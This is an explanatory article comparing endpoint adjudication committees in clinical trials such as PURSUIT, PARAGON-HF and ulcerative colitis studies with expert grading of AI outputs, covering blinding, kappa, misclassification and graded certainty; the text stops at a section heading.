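# What clinical trial endpoint adjudication teaches about expert grading of AI outputs

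## What endpoint adjudication and expert grading of AI outputs are

In endpoint adjudication, a group of independent experts reads the medical records of a clinical trial patient who may have had a heart attack, a stroke or another event counted in the trial, and decides whether the event meets a definition written beforehand. In expert grading of AI outputs, people with professional knowledge read what an AI system has produced, such as an answer to a medical question or a piece of code, and judge how good it is.

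The headline results of a drug trial (fewer heart attacks on the new drug) and an AI evaluation (the model did as well as the professionals) are both totals of many expert judgements, so bias in the judgements biases the total. Trials have used central committees to make these judgements for decades, while expert grading of language models is much newer and its practices are less settled.

### Why trials have adjudication committees

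A randomised trial assigns patients to different treatments by chance and compares what happens to them. Since only chance decides who gets which treatment, a later difference between the groups that is too large for luck is evidence that the treatment caused it. The endpoint is the event or measurement compared between the groups and used to judge the treatment, such as a heart attack within a year. Trials of heart drugs often combine several events into one endpoint, typically cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke. They commonly report the result as a hazard ratio, which is the rate of events under one treatment divided by the rate under the other, so a ratio below 1 favours the first.

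The site investigator, the doctor who treats the patient at a participating hospital, is the first to report an event. A large trial has many such doctors, and one may call a small rise in a blood marker a heart attack where another would not. Definitions also vary. Held (2018) points out in *When do we need clinical endpoint adjudication in clinical trials?* that there are several definitions of bleeding, that single trials often include more than one of them, and that experts have revised the definition of a heart attack several times. A central committee can at least apply one definition to every patient. In the process that Khan, Usman and colleagues describe in *Endpoint adjudication in cardiovascular clinical trials*, the analysis then uses only the events that the committee found to meet that definition.

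Knowing which treatment a patient is getting may also bias site investigators. In an open-label trial, where patients and doctors know the treatment, a doctor who expects a new drug to cause bleeding may be readier to call an ambiguous episode a bleed. Blinding the adjudicators, which means not telling them the treatment, is meant to keep that expectation out of the final decision. In *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers adjudication committees most useful when endpoints are subjective or need a complex definition, and when the trial does not conceal the treatment. Death from any cause, by contrast, leaves little to interpret. A Danish trial of a faster way to rule out heart attacks, *A multicentre, randomized, controlled open-label trial to compare an Accelerated Rule-Out protocol*, takes deaths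 from the national register.

According to the same Danish protocol, the adjudicators are officially blinded to the patient's group, but in most cases they could work it out from the medical record. The degree of blinding therefore depends on what the records reveal.

Regulators encourage adjudication more than they require it. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes the international guideline on running trials as *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), and the US FDA publishes it as *E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice* (2025). Under the guideline, a sponsor (the company or institution responsible for a trial) may set up an adjudication committee where appropriate. The committee should typically work blind, even when the trial is open-label. Its members should have relevant expertise and managed conflicts of interest, follow written procedures and document their decisions.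 The EMA's *Reflection paper on assessment of cardiovascular safety profile of medicinal products* (2016) goes further for the heart safety of long-term medicines for conditions such as diabetes and obesity, calling for an independent committee to adjudicate every major cardiovascular event in the combined endpoint.

This guidance leaves much open, including how many adjudicators should read each case and how they should settle disagreements. In *Centralized adjudication of cardiovascular end points in cardiovascular and noncardiovascular pharmacologic trials*, Rosano, Mahaffey and colleagues report on a meeting that the FDA cosponsored in November 2013. They say the field lacked widely accepted standards or a definitive regulatory policy on how to run these committees. Five years later Held, whose Swedish centre had been adjudicating for ten years, still found no gold standard for the process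 and little published research on how best to organise it. The procedures below are therefore customs that experienced people have converged on. They may well be good, but nobody has tested most of them against the alternatives.

Many trials have both an adjudication committee and a data monitoring committee, and the two are easy to confuse. Adjudicators judge individual events without knowing which treatment the patient received. A data monitoring committee reviews the accumulating results for each treatment group and recommends whether the sponsor should continue, change or stop the trial. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) advises against letting members of the monitoring committee adjudicate, because they have seen unblinded data. If adjudicators decide cases promptly, the monitoring committee has cleaner data to review.

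### One suspected heart attack, from hospital to database

Suppose the organisers of a trial of a blood-thinning drug write a charter, which sets the definitions, who the reviewers are, the evidence reviewers will see and the rule for settling disagreements. Much later, a patient in the trial comes to hospital with chest pain. The site investigator suspects a heart attack and enters it on the trial's electronic form.

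The report goes to an endpoint office, whose coordinators ask the hospital for the documents the charter lists for that type of event. In Held's account, these include hospital notes, electrocardiograms, laboratory reports and images of the coronary arteries. If something is missing, the office sends a query and waits. In an open-label trial, someone also has to remove clues to which treatment the patient received. Under the protocol of a British aspirin trial, *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, each notification of a possible endpoint triggers both the collection and the redaction of records. The finished package, usually a single electronic file, is called the dossier.

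Two reviewers, typically cardiologists for a case like this, then read the dossier independently. If they agree on every aspect, the case is closed. If they don't, the charter decides what happens next, and charters differ:

- In a later review of blocked-artery events in a drug trial, *Retrospective analysis of arterial occlusive events in the PACE trial*, a third cardiologist read the disputed heart cases, and a panel meeting took any that three votes had not settled. Deaths always needed a consensus.
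- In the aspirin trial the two reviewers talk the case over, and the committee's chair decides if they still disagree.
- A trial of a heart-failure drug in Chagas disease, *CHARITY*, required only one committee member per event. That member saw the site investigator's interpretation and stated in writing whether to accept it.

The procedure in CHARITY takes less work but is a weaker check, because a reviewer who starts from somebody else's answer has to find a reason to change it. The organisers did train the adjudicators on test cases beforehand.

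Once every event has a decision, the trial's staff lock the database against further changes. They reveal the treatment assignments and compare the groups only after the lock, so nobody can change the decision on a borderline heart attack after finding out which drug the change would help.

### One AI answer, from prompt to score

Now suppose researchers want to know whether a language model gives sound answers to patients' questions. They collect questions, put them to the model and save the answers. They recruit physicians as expert graders and give them a standard to apply, which may be a rubric (a written list of criteria), a rating scale or just an instruction to pick the better of two answers. Careful researchers hide which model or person wrote each answer and shuffle the order. The researchers then combine the physicians' grades into a score for the model. In some projects, an automated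 grader (another language model) takes over much of the grading.

Researchers at Apple provide a fairly careful example. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) had language models label thousands of consumer health questions by topic, purpose and level of risk, then asked physicians whether the labels were reasonable. The physicians graded labels rather than full answers, but the steps are the same. Two physicians, an internist and an ophthalmologist, independently reviewed 80 questions, with the label definitions on screen. Two models had disagreed on half of these questions, and for those the physicians saw the competing labels as "Model A" and "Model B", assigned at random. They rated each label from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as reasonable.

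An adjudicator would recognize the written definitions, the independent reading and the blinding, but not the way the researchers handled disagreements. When the two physicians differed, no third physician or panel decided between them; the researchers pooled the two sets of ratings. The physicians also judged a label they had been shown, much as CHARITY's adjudicators judged the investigator's diagnosis.

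| | Adjudicating an event | Grading an AI output |
|---|---|---|
| What arrives | A suspected event that a hospital reports | An output that a model produced for a chosen prompt |
| Written standard | Definitions in the charter | A rubric, a scale or an instruction to pick the better output |
| Evidence | A dossier of medical records | The prompt and the output, sometimes with reference material |
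| What stays hidden | The patient's treatment | The model or person behind the output |
| Assessors | Commonly two, independently | Varies from project to project |
| Disagreement | A third reviewer, the chair or a panel decides | Researchers often average or pool the grades |
| Final use | Comparing treatment groups | Comparing models with each other or with people |

### Two kinds of error

Adjudicators and graders both make mistakes. Counting a non-event as an event, or the reverse, is called misclassification, and how much harm it does depends on where the mistakes occur.

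Suppose adjudicators wrongly accept one in twenty harmless episodes of chest pain as heart attacks, and do so equally often in both treatment groups. This is called non-differential misclassification, and it usually makes the treatments look more alike than they are. If the adjudicators instead wrongly accept one in twenty harmless episodes under the old drug and one in ten under the new one, the misclassification is differential. It can create an apparent difference between two equally good drugs, or hide a real one. Enrolling more patients makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

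The same distinction applies to grading AI outputs. A grader who is harsh with every output lowers all the scores but may not change the ranking of models, while one who recognises a model's style and likes it can change the ranking. Blinding is meant to reduce differential error, and clear definitions and second readers should reduce both kinds.

### Agreement, and why two measures of it can conflict

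Researchers rarely know the true answer for each case, so they often measure how far the assessors agree instead. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases on which two assessors give the same verdict. But assessors can agree by chance. Two graders who accept nearly every answer will agree nearly all the time, even if they haven't read the answers.

Kappa is a measure that tries to subtract the luck. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the most that the assessors could have achieved beyond chance:

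kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here are invented results for two graders who each accept or reject the same 100 answers.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 91 | 4 | 95 |
| A rejects | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 92 of the 100 answers, accepting 91 and rejecting 1, but most of that agreement could arise by chance because each grader accepts 95% of the answers. If their verdicts were independent, they would both accept 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of answers and both reject 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, for a chance agreement of 90.5%. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. If half the answers had been bad, with 46 joint acceptances, 46 joint rejections and the same eight disagreements, agreement would still be 92%, but kappa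 would be 0.84.

Rajkomar and colleagues found this pattern, which they call the "kappa paradox", citing a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti. Both of their physicians judged the label reasonable for 94 to 95% of questions, depending on the type of label, while kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18. For the risk labels, the published percentages imply that one physician accepted all 64 labels compared and the other accepted 60. Chance agreement then equals observed agreement, so kappa is zero.

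Rajkomar and colleagues attribute the low figure to the lopsided ratings and believe the physicians really did agree. This is plausible, since the disagreements were few and involved borderline scores. But a physician who clicked "reasonable" every time without reading would have produced the same row of acceptances. With so few rejections, the sample contains very little evidence on whether these two physicians would recognise a bad label, and a different statistic would not add any.

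A low kappa does not always result from one label being much more common than another. The same researchers compared the two models' labels on 4,967 questions. The models agreed 92.3% of the time on whose health the question concerned, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed 92.8% of the time on whether the question needed clarification, but the kappa was only 0.17. The models also differed noticeably in how often they applied that label, which percent agreement alone would not have shown.

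Researchers at the University of the Witwatersrand report a similar split in *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (2026). Their experts appraised 24 research papers, rather than AI outputs, to set a standard for comparison with the models. Three experts read each paper, and at least two of them gave the same answer to 310 of 336 multiple-choice questions, or 92%. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can be used with more than two assessors, was only 0.34. The researchers regarded alpha as misleading with so few raters and devised their own scores. But two of three raters can easily agree by chance. If three people picked at random among four options, at least two would agree more than 60% of the time, and with two options at least two would always agree.

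It seems best, then, to report both measures along with the full table of counts. Even that doesn't show that the assessors are right, because two physicians who share a mistaken belief can agree perfectly. Checking correctness requires an outside standard. Researchers can mix in known items, which are cases of established quality, and see how the graders judge them. Or they can draw an audit sample, a random selection of cheaply assessed cases that better assessors judge again. CHARITY trained its adjudicators on test cases that are close to known items, but the adjudicators judged them before the trial's dossiers began to arrive, so the results can't show whether they kept to the same standard afterward.

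## PURSUIT and PARAGON-HF: finding, defining and confirming an event

The patient with chest pain in the earlier example reached the adjudicators only because a site investigator suspected a heart attack. Without that suspicion, there would have been no dossier to review. Some trials therefore search their data for unreported events. The number of events a trial counts then depends on how widely it searches, how it defines the event and how much evidence it requires. Two large heart trials show how much these choices can matter.

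### How PURSUIT searched for heart attacks

PURSUIT compared eptifibatide, a drug that stops blood platelets from clumping, with a placebo. It enrolled 10,948 patients with symptoms of a heart attack or a threatened one, at 726 hospitals in 27 countries. The endpoint was death or a heart attack within 30 days. Some patients were already having a heart attack when they joined, so only a new one counted.

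Mahaffey, Harrington and colleagues (2001), in *Systematic adjudication of myocardial infarction end-points in an international clinical trial*, describe the search. A computer program went through the data on every patient looking for triggers, which included:

- a raised level of cardiac enzymes, which damaged heart muscle releases into the blood
- signs of a heart attack on an electrocardiogram, according to a separate laboratory that read the traces blind
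- another episode of ischaemia, in which too little blood reaches the heart
- an urgent procedure to restore blood flow
- a site investigator's own report of a heart attack

The screen was deliberately broad and flagged 5,005 patients, or 46% of the trial, nearly double the share that the same group had reviewed in two other trials. It also depended on unusually complete data. Results for the main enzyme were missing for only 26 patients.

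For each flagged patient, staff assembled a dossier, translated into English where necessary, and two blinded physicians read it independently. A committee of senior cardiologists, also blinded, settled disagreements by consensus without knowing what the first two physicians had decided. The committee also re-read 10% of the cases on which the first two had agreed, and found no inconsistencies. This is evidence against carelessness, but weaker evidence against any habit of judgement that the whole group shared.

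The process confirmed 1,415 heart attacks. The hospitals had reported 766.

| | Committee: heart attack | Committee: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital: heart attack | 599 | 167 | 766 |
| Hospital: none | 816 | 9,366 | 10,182 |
| Total | 1,415 | 9,533 | 10,948 |

The two sources agree on 91% of patients, but kappa is about 0.50 because most patients had no heart attack according to either source. The "none" column also includes 5,943 patients whom the program never flagged, so the physicians never read their records.

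A committee that only checks hospital reports can lower the count but never raise it. In PURSUIT, such a committee would have seen 766 cases and confirmed 599, missing more than half of the heart attacks that the wider search found. Counting an AI system's errors from user complaints has the same problem, because expert graders can reject unfounded complaints but can't add errors that no user noticed. Searching also has problems. Sending a committee only the suspected events can introduce bias, and heart attacks found by triggers later became part of the dispute over the PLATO trial.

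### Why the hospitals and the committee disagreed

The hospitals and the committee used the same written definition, which the organisers had put in the protocol, presented at meetings and repeated in newsletters. The hospitals and the committee still disagreed about 983 patients, a fifth of those flagged. *Disagreements between central clinical events committee and site investigator assessments* (2001), a companion paper, re-examined these cases.

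Of the 816 heart attacks that only the committee counted, 271 were enzyme rises in patients with no symptoms and no change on the electrocardiogram. Another 217 came with clinical signs of ischaemia, and 289 followed bypass surgery or a procedure to open an artery. Many doctors call a small rise an "enzyme leak" rather than a heart attack. Under the trial's definition, a single reading above the normal limit could be enough to count as a heart attack, unless it followed a procedure or a recent heart attack. So in many of these cases the hospital doctor had probably seen the same result as the committee and followed ordinary practice instead of the protocol.

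In 64 of the 167 errors in the other direction, the hospital had counted the heart attack the patient was having when they joined the trial, which the protocol excluded. In 34 there was ischaemia but no evidence of lasting damage, and in 29 the doctor suspected a heart attack at the time of death without records to support it.

The kinds of additional heart attacks the committee identified also varied by region, although the same definition applied everywhere. Bypass surgery accounted for 46% of them in North America and 3% in Eastern Europe, where silent enzyme rises and ischaemic episodes made up nearly all of them.

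### What each count did to the effect of eptifibatide

The table gives the share of patients who died or had a heart attack within 30 days, for the high-dose and placebo groups that the main analysis compared. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the drug had no effect. Researchers conventionally look for a p-value below 0.05.

| Who decided | Eptifibatide | Placebo | Difference | p-value |
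|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8.1% | 10.0% | 1.9 points | 0.0007 |
| Committee | 14.2% | 15.7% | 1.5 points | 0.042 |
| Committee, without 98 doubtful heart attacks | 13.3% | 14.9% | 1.6 points | 0.021 |

The official result used the committee's count and was statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin than the result from the hospitals' count. The two counts differed more for heart attacks alone. The hospitals found a reduction from 7.8% to 6.2% (p = 0.002), while the committee found a reduction from 13.6% to 12.6% (p = 0.137), which is weak evidence of any effect.

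The committee added a net 6.4 percentage points to the event rate in the eptifibatide group and 5.8 in the placebo group. If the added events had been the kind of heart attack eptifibatide prevents, the drug group should have had fewer of them, but it didn't. Mahaffey and colleagues suspect that small enzyme rises and cases with conflicting evidence diluted a real effect. The hospitals' count may also have overstated the effect by chance.

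Later deaths give some support to the committee. Between 30 days and six months, the death rate was 5.4% among patients whose heart attack only the committee had counted, 5.7% among those whose heart attack both sources had recognised, and 2.1% among those with none. The patients with additional events were therefore at higher risk, but an enzyme rise can be a sign of a frail patient or a difficult operation, so the death rates don't establish that eptifibatide could have prevented the events.

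The third row of the table comes from an early attempt to grade certainty. Cardiologists who did not know the treatment reviewed again the heart attacks that the committee had found and the hospitals had not, except those that followed a procedure. They judged 98 of 540 to be of low certainty, meaning that only some clinicians would call them heart attacks. Excluding these lowered the p-value from 0.042 to 0.021. I would not rely much on this result when analysing the trial, because the cardiologists did the work after the main results were public and graded only one kind of disputed case. Excluding the low-certainty cases also did not explain why eptifibatide seemed to work in North America but not in Eastern Europe. Such cases were much more common in Eastern Europe (24%) than in North America (2%), but with them removed the Eastern European groups were still level, at 18.0% and 17.9%.

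### PARAGON-HF: a result on the borderline

In PURSUIT the committee nearly doubled the hospitals' count. In PARAGON-HF, a trial of a heart-failure drug, a committee reduced it.

PARAGON-HF enrolled patients with heart failure whose hearts still pumped out at least 45% of the blood in the main chamber with each beat. No drug was approved for them in the United States at the time. The trial assigned 4,822 patients to sacubitril/valsartan, which Novartis sells as Entresto, or to valsartan alone, and neither patients nor doctors knew which. The endpoint combined cardiovascular deaths with all hospital admissions for heart failure, including repeats. The result was therefore a rate ratio, which is read like a hazard ratio but counts every event, not just a patient's first.

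The briefing document that the FDA (2020) prepared for its outside advisers sets out what the committee required for an admission to count:

- a hospital stay that ran overnight
- at least one symptom of worsening heart failure, such as increasing breathlessness
- at least two signs from a list that included rapid weight gain, fluid in the lungs and a raised blood marker
- treatment for it, such as diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) into a vein, or a new or doubled dose by mouth

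In PARAGON-HF, as in PURSUIT, two physicians read each case and the committee settled disagreements. If the records showed only one sign of heart failure, the admission did not meet the definition, even if the patient had actually had three.

By the committee's count, the rate ratio was 0.87, meaning a 13% lower rate of events on the new drug. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.75 to 1.01, so it just included 1, which means no effect. The threshold for success was a one-sided p-value of 0.024, set to allow for the added chance of a false positive from an interim look at the data. The actual p-value was 0.029, so PARAGON-HF failed by its own rule.

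The FDA's reviewers then looked at the results that other ways of counting would have given. The p-values here are two-sided, so the trial's threshold corresponds to 0.048.

| Events counted | New drug | Valsartan | Rate ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by the committee (the planned analysis) | 894 | 1,009 | 0.87 (0.75–1.01) | 0.059 |
| The same, plus confirmed urgent visits without an overnight stay | 934 | 1,064 | 0.86 (0.75–0.99) | 0.040 |
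| Confirmed, plus rejected admissions weighted by probability | about 998 | about 1,133 | 0.87 (0.75–0.997) | 0.045 |
| Reported by investigators | 1,064 | 1,241 | 0.84 (0.74–0.97) | 0.014 |

The second row shows a planned exploratory analysis. The reviewers thought it reasonable because whether a patient stays overnight can depend on local custom. The analyses in the last two rows were not planned.

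The third row shows the readjudication. At the FDA's request, three independent heart-failure experts, working blind, re-read the admissions that investigators had reported and the committee had rejected. Each expert gave every admission a probability of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% that it was for heart failure, rather than a yes-or-no vote, and the analysts averaged the three. They then made 1,000 copies of the trial's data. An admission with an average of 75% had a 75% chance of being counted in each copy, so it counted in about 750 of them. The analysts ran the analysis on every copy and combined the results, a method called multiple imputation, so the final interval reflects the uncertainty about individual admissions. On average, each copy restored about 104 of the rejected admissions to the new drug's group and 124 to the valsartan group.

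The FDA's reviewers attributed the smaller p-values to the larger number of events. This seems right for the readjudication, where the rate ratio stayed at 0.87 and only the interval narrowed. But it only partly explains the p-value of 0.014 from the investigators' count. Judging from the published intervals, the extra precision alone would have lowered the p-value to roughly 0.04. The rest of the drop came from the rate ratio falling to 0.84.

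Counting repeat admissions also affected the result. When only each patient's first event counts, the hazard ratio is 0.92 using the committee's figures and 0.91 using the investigators', and both confidence intervals include 1.

### What a demand for full documentation costs

When adjudicators use a stricter definition of an event, they raise specificity, the share of non-events they correctly reject, but lower sensitivity, the share of real events they correctly accept. According to the FDA, the PARAGON-HF committee's charter was written to achieve high specificity, even if sensitivity was low.

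Strict adjudication has a statistical advantage, because missing the same share of real events in both groups doesn't change the estimated ratio, whereas adding equal numbers of false events pulls it towards no effect. Take an invented trial with 1,000 real admissions on the old drug and 870 on the new one, a ratio of 0.87. If strict adjudicators miss 30% of admissions in both groups, the counts fall to 700 and 609, and the ratio is still 0.87. If lenient adjudicators instead let in 200 irrelevant admissions per group, the counts rise to 1,200 and 1,070, and the ratio moves to 0.89. But strict adjudication also makes the estimate less precise. With 30% fewer events, the uncertainty around the ratio grows by roughly a fifth, which is enough to make a borderline trial miss statistical significance.

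The value of strict adjudication depends on what the rejected events are. In PARAGON-HF, the committee rejected 247 admissions on the new drug and 315 on valsartan, in groups of almost the same size. If most of these admissions had been unrelated to heart failure, we would expect similar numbers in each group. Instead, the gap is proportionally larger than among the confirmed admissions (690 against 797). Chance may explain some of this, especially since a few patients had many admissions, but the gap is hard to explain if the committee was mainly removing unrelated events.

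A rejection by the PARAGON-HF committee usually meant that the evidence for heart failure was insufficient, and only sometimes that the event was not heart failure. Nearly 92% of the rejected cases failed because the paperwork did not establish the required signs, symptoms and treatment, according to an earlier analysis cited in *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024). The three experts did, however, give 95 of the 562 rejected admissions a zero probability of being heart failure events.

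Other studies handle sparse records differently. The University of North Carolina (UNC) instructs reviewers of heart-failure cases to use separate codes for cases where the evidence suggests that the patient did not have heart failure and cases with too little documentation to tell. ASCEND, a large trial run mostly by post, counted events that patients had reported unless the records refuted them, according to *Streamlined mail-based methods for large randomised trials*. The paper adds that this might be a poor rule for outcomes that patients report unreliably.

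An expert grader who can't verify a claim in an AI system's answer can likewise mark it wrong, let it stand, or record that the evidence doesn't settle it. If the instructions don't specify which to do, graders will presumably make different choices.

### The 2024 comparison across heart-failure trials

The PARAGON-HF result could have been a fluke, so it helps that Wandel and colleagues made the same comparison for other trials. They used patient data from seven double-blind trials, with 46,691 patients in total, in which blinded committees had adjudicated heart-failure admissions and cardiovascular deaths.

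The committees confirmed 88% to 99% of the cardiovascular deaths that investigators reported, but only 62% to 88% of the heart-failure admissions. Low rates are partly by design, because trials encourage investigators to report anything that might qualify and let the committee decide what does.

In PARAGON-HF, patients died at about the same rate whether the committee had confirmed or rejected their admission. There were 9.8 deaths per 100 patient-years after a confirmed admission and 9.3 after a rejected one, against 3.7 among patients with no reported admission. This comparison has the same weakness as the death rates in PURSUIT. Wandel and colleagues point out that a hospital stay for any reason is a bad sign in these patients, so a rejected admission could predict death even if it was not for heart failure.

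It matters more whether the committees changed the drugs' estimated effects. To test this, the researchers compared each trial's hazard ratio based on the committee's events with the one based on the investigators' events. They summarised the match with R², which is 1 if one set of hazard ratios perfectly predicts the other.

| Endpoint | R² (95% interval) | Typical change in precision with investigators' reports |
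|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death | 0.80 (0.53–0.93) | 11% lower |
| Heart-failure admission | 0.57 (0.10–0.83) | 24% higher |
| Either | 0.79 (0.46–0.93) | 8% higher |

The last column is the researchers' measure of information gained, based on the variance of the estimate. The committees made little difference for the combined endpoint, which was the main interest in most of these trials. For admissions alone, the results matched less closely, but the interval from these seven trials is too wide to estimate the difference well. Adjudication seemed to make the estimates for cardiovascular death more precise, so we can't conclude that it always loses information.

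Novartis sponsored all seven trials, several of the researchers worked there, and the company had an obvious interest in the investigators' count from PARAGON-HF. I don't think that explains the pattern, which rests on simple counts from blinded trials, but it is a reason to repeat the comparison elsewhere. The larger limitation is that all seven trials were double-blind, so they provide little evidence about open-label trials. Wandel and colleagues conclude that organisers should decide trial by trial whether to adjudicate heart-failure events, and that committees can give investigators the benefit of the doubt.

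### Recording how sure the adjudicators are

If so many rejected admissions were probably real, one remedy is to loosen the definition, and another is to stop requiring a yes-or-no decision. The FDA's reviewers wrote that they would like to consider giving events "partial credit" according to the strength of the evidence. Their colleague Dr Stockbridge told the advisers that splitting events into two classes was "wasteful of information", according to MDedge's report of the meeting.

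The readjudication shows how much information a yes-or-no verdict can leave out. Of the 562 rejected admissions, all three experts were certain that 17 were for heart failure and that 95 were not. The other 450 (80%) fell somewhere in between, but the original committee had recorded them all as "no".

Another committee might have recorded many of them as "yes". In a trial of the diabetes drug sitagliptin, two expert groups separately adjudicated 998 possible heart-failure admissions. *Re‐adjudication of the Trial Evaluating Cardiovascular Outcomes with Sitagliptin (TECOS)* reports that they agreed on 82.7%, and the published counts give a kappa of about 0.60. The second group rejected 102 admissions that the first had accepted and accepted 71 that the first had rejected. The comparison with placebo barely changed because the disagreements mostly cancelled out, but they suggest that many individual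 verdicts were close calls.

The statistician Frank Harrell makes the general case. Harrell (2024), in *Adjudication and Statistical Efficiency*, ranks four ways of combining independent adjudicators, from the most informative to the least:

1. Each gives a probability, and the analysis uses the average.
2. Each gives a probability, and the event counts if the average passes a limit fixed in advance.
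3. Each votes yes or no, and the analysis uses the share of yes votes.
4. Each votes yes or no, and the majority wins.

Suppose three adjudicators privately put the chance of a heart attack at 60%, 60% and 10%. A majority vote would count this as a heart attack, but averaging would not if the threshold were 50%, because the average is 43%. Voting also produces the same unanimous yes whether all three adjudicators are 55% sure or 95% sure.

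Harrell argues from statistical principle, and I find the argument persuasive as far as it goes, but it assumes that experts' probabilities are reliable. One cardiologist's 75% may be another's 50%, and when a page is missing from the record, an expert may be guessing from what such patients usually have. Averaging several experts' ratings helps with the first problem but not the second. We could check whether events rated at 75% are real about three times in four by using cases whose true status is known, but those are scarce in heart failure.

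### Choosing the rule after seeing the result

The harder objection is that the FDA asked for the readjudication after the strict count had narrowly missed statistical significance. Had that count succeeded, there would have been little reason to ask whether it was too strict. A sponsor who can try a second way of counting only when the first fails gets an extra chance to succeed with a drug that does nothing, and the reported p-value isn't adjusted for this. Blinding the three experts keeps them from favouring one group, but it doesn't remove the bias that comes from deciding to run the analysis after the first count failed.

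The experts also re-read only the rejected admissions, so the readjudication could only add events. If partial credit is the right principle, a confirmed admission with thin evidence should also count as less than a full event. Nobody knows what the p-value would have been then, but the upper limit of the confidence interval was 0.997, so a small change would have been enough to make the result non-significant again.

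The FDA's reviewers agreed that analyses nobody had specified in advance give some support but lack the rigour of prespecified ones. They still thought the evidence as a whole might justify approval, partly because the drug already had a proven benefit in patients with weaker hearts. The advisers voted 12 to 1 that the data supported its use, according to Novartis (2020). The FDA later widened the approved use, and Physician's Weekly reported an estimate that 1.8 million patients were now eligible. It also quoted the cardiologist Clyde Yancy, who wrote in an accompanying editorial that "nontrivial questions" remained.

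A trial can still use graded certainty if it plans for it. The charter can specify, before the first patient enrols, that adjudicators will give probabilities and how the analysis will use them. The two trials show that this choice should not be left until later, because neither the broad nor the narrow count is always the cautious one. The more inclusive count weakened the result in PURSUIT and strengthened it in PARAGON-HF. A sponsor free to choose afterwards would have taken the narrow count in PURSUIT and the broad one in PARAGON-HF, and could have given a respectable clinical reason both times.

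## Ulcerative colitis trials: how many readers to use and which cases to send them

In trials of ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the large bowel, a doctor passes a camera into the bowel (an endoscopy) and scores the inflammation from 0 to 3. The score helps decide whether a patient is ill enough to enter the trial, and often whether the treatment worked. The committees in PURSUIT and PARAGON-HF judged only what happened to patients who had already joined.

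The doctor can record the examination, so a central reader elsewhere can score the same video without knowing which treatment the patient received. Organisers can send a video to one reader or to seven, which makes colitis convenient for studying how many readers a trial needs.

### The mesalamine trial

*The role of centralized reading of endoscopy in a randomized controlled trial* (2013), by Feagan, Sandborn and colleagues, reports a double-blind trial of a high-strength tablet of mesalamine, a standard colitis drug. The trial assigned 281 patients in Belarus, India, Turkey and Ukraine to the drug or a placebo. To enter, a patient needed an endoscopy score of at least 2 from the site doctor. The trial used the site doctor's score because internet connections in 2009 were too slow to get a central reading in time. A single blinded central reader also scored the videos, for quality control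 and training.

The endpoint was remission after six weeks, defined as normal stool frequency, no bleeding and no urgency. The trial narrowly failed, but the drug did significantly better than the placebo among the 194 of 281 patients whose entry score the central reader had confirmed.

| Patients analysed | Mesalamine | Placebo | Difference (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 281 | 30.0% | 20.6% | 9.4 points (−0.7 to 19.4) | 0.069 |
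| The 194 whom the central reader confirmed | 29.0% | 13.8% | 15 points (3.5 to 26.0) | 0.011 |

Remission was defined without the endoscopy, so the central reader affected which patients were counted but not whether a patient was in remission. Subtracting one row from the other shows that, among the 87 patients left out, remission occurred in 11 of 33 on mesalamine and 17 of 54 on placebo, about a third of each group. Feagan and colleagues think these patients had little active inflammation and were likely to do well whatever they were given, so including them hid the drug's effect.

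That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the second p-value suggests. With so few patients left out, the gap between a 15-point effect in one set of patients and a 2-point effect in the other could easily be chance. The 87 were also split unevenly between the groups (33 against 54), although the doctors had recorded the videos before treatment began. An imbalance that large would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred. It gave the placebo group more of the patients who tended to recover anyway, which by itself lowered the drug's measured effect by about 1.6 points in the full analysis. As with PARAGON-HF, it is not hard to find an analysis in which a narrowly failed trial succeeds. This trial's result also becomes significant (35.1% against 20.9%, p = 0.018) if one leaves out a single country where patients did better on placebo.

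### Why the site doctors gave higher scores

At entry, the central reader scored 35% of patients lower than the site doctor had and 20% higher. By week 10, the figures were 13% and 11%. Feagan and colleagues suspect that doctors had raised borderline scores to get patients into the trial, and stopped once the score no longer affected entry.

However, honest random errors would produce some of the same pattern, because only patients whose doctor gave them at least a 2 joined the trial. The central reader could correct the scores of patients who joined because they were scored too high, but the comparison left out patients who were kept from joining because they were scored too low. The lopsided corrections show that many scores near the threshold were unreliable, but they are weaker evidence about the doctors' motives.

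Feagan and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is equivalent to a form of kappa. Between the site doctors and the central reader, it was 0.11 at entry and 0.44 at week 10. Among seven central readers who scored 50 of the later videos, it was 0.79. The entry figure calls for caution because nearly every patient had a site score of 2 or 3 at that point, and a narrow range of scores lowers the intraclass correlation in the same way that lopsided ratings lower kappa.

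This effect was strong in TURANDOT, a later colitis trial. *Alternative Endoscopy Reading Paradigms Determine Score Reliability and Effect Size* (Reinisch, Pradhan and colleagues, 2023) compared two rounds of central reading of the same videos. The two readings matched for 68.6% of patients at entry and 62.5% at week 12, yet the intraclass correlation rose from 0.475 to 0.775 because the week 12 scores covered a wider range, from 0 to 3.

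TURANDOT also gives reason to doubt that one central reader can serve as the standard. Its central readers, drawn from a pool of five trained on the same protocols, still disagreed on about a third of the videos. The choice of reader also affected the results, with 31.5% of patients improved at week 12 according to the site doctors and 18.3% according to the first central reading.

### How errors shrink a difference

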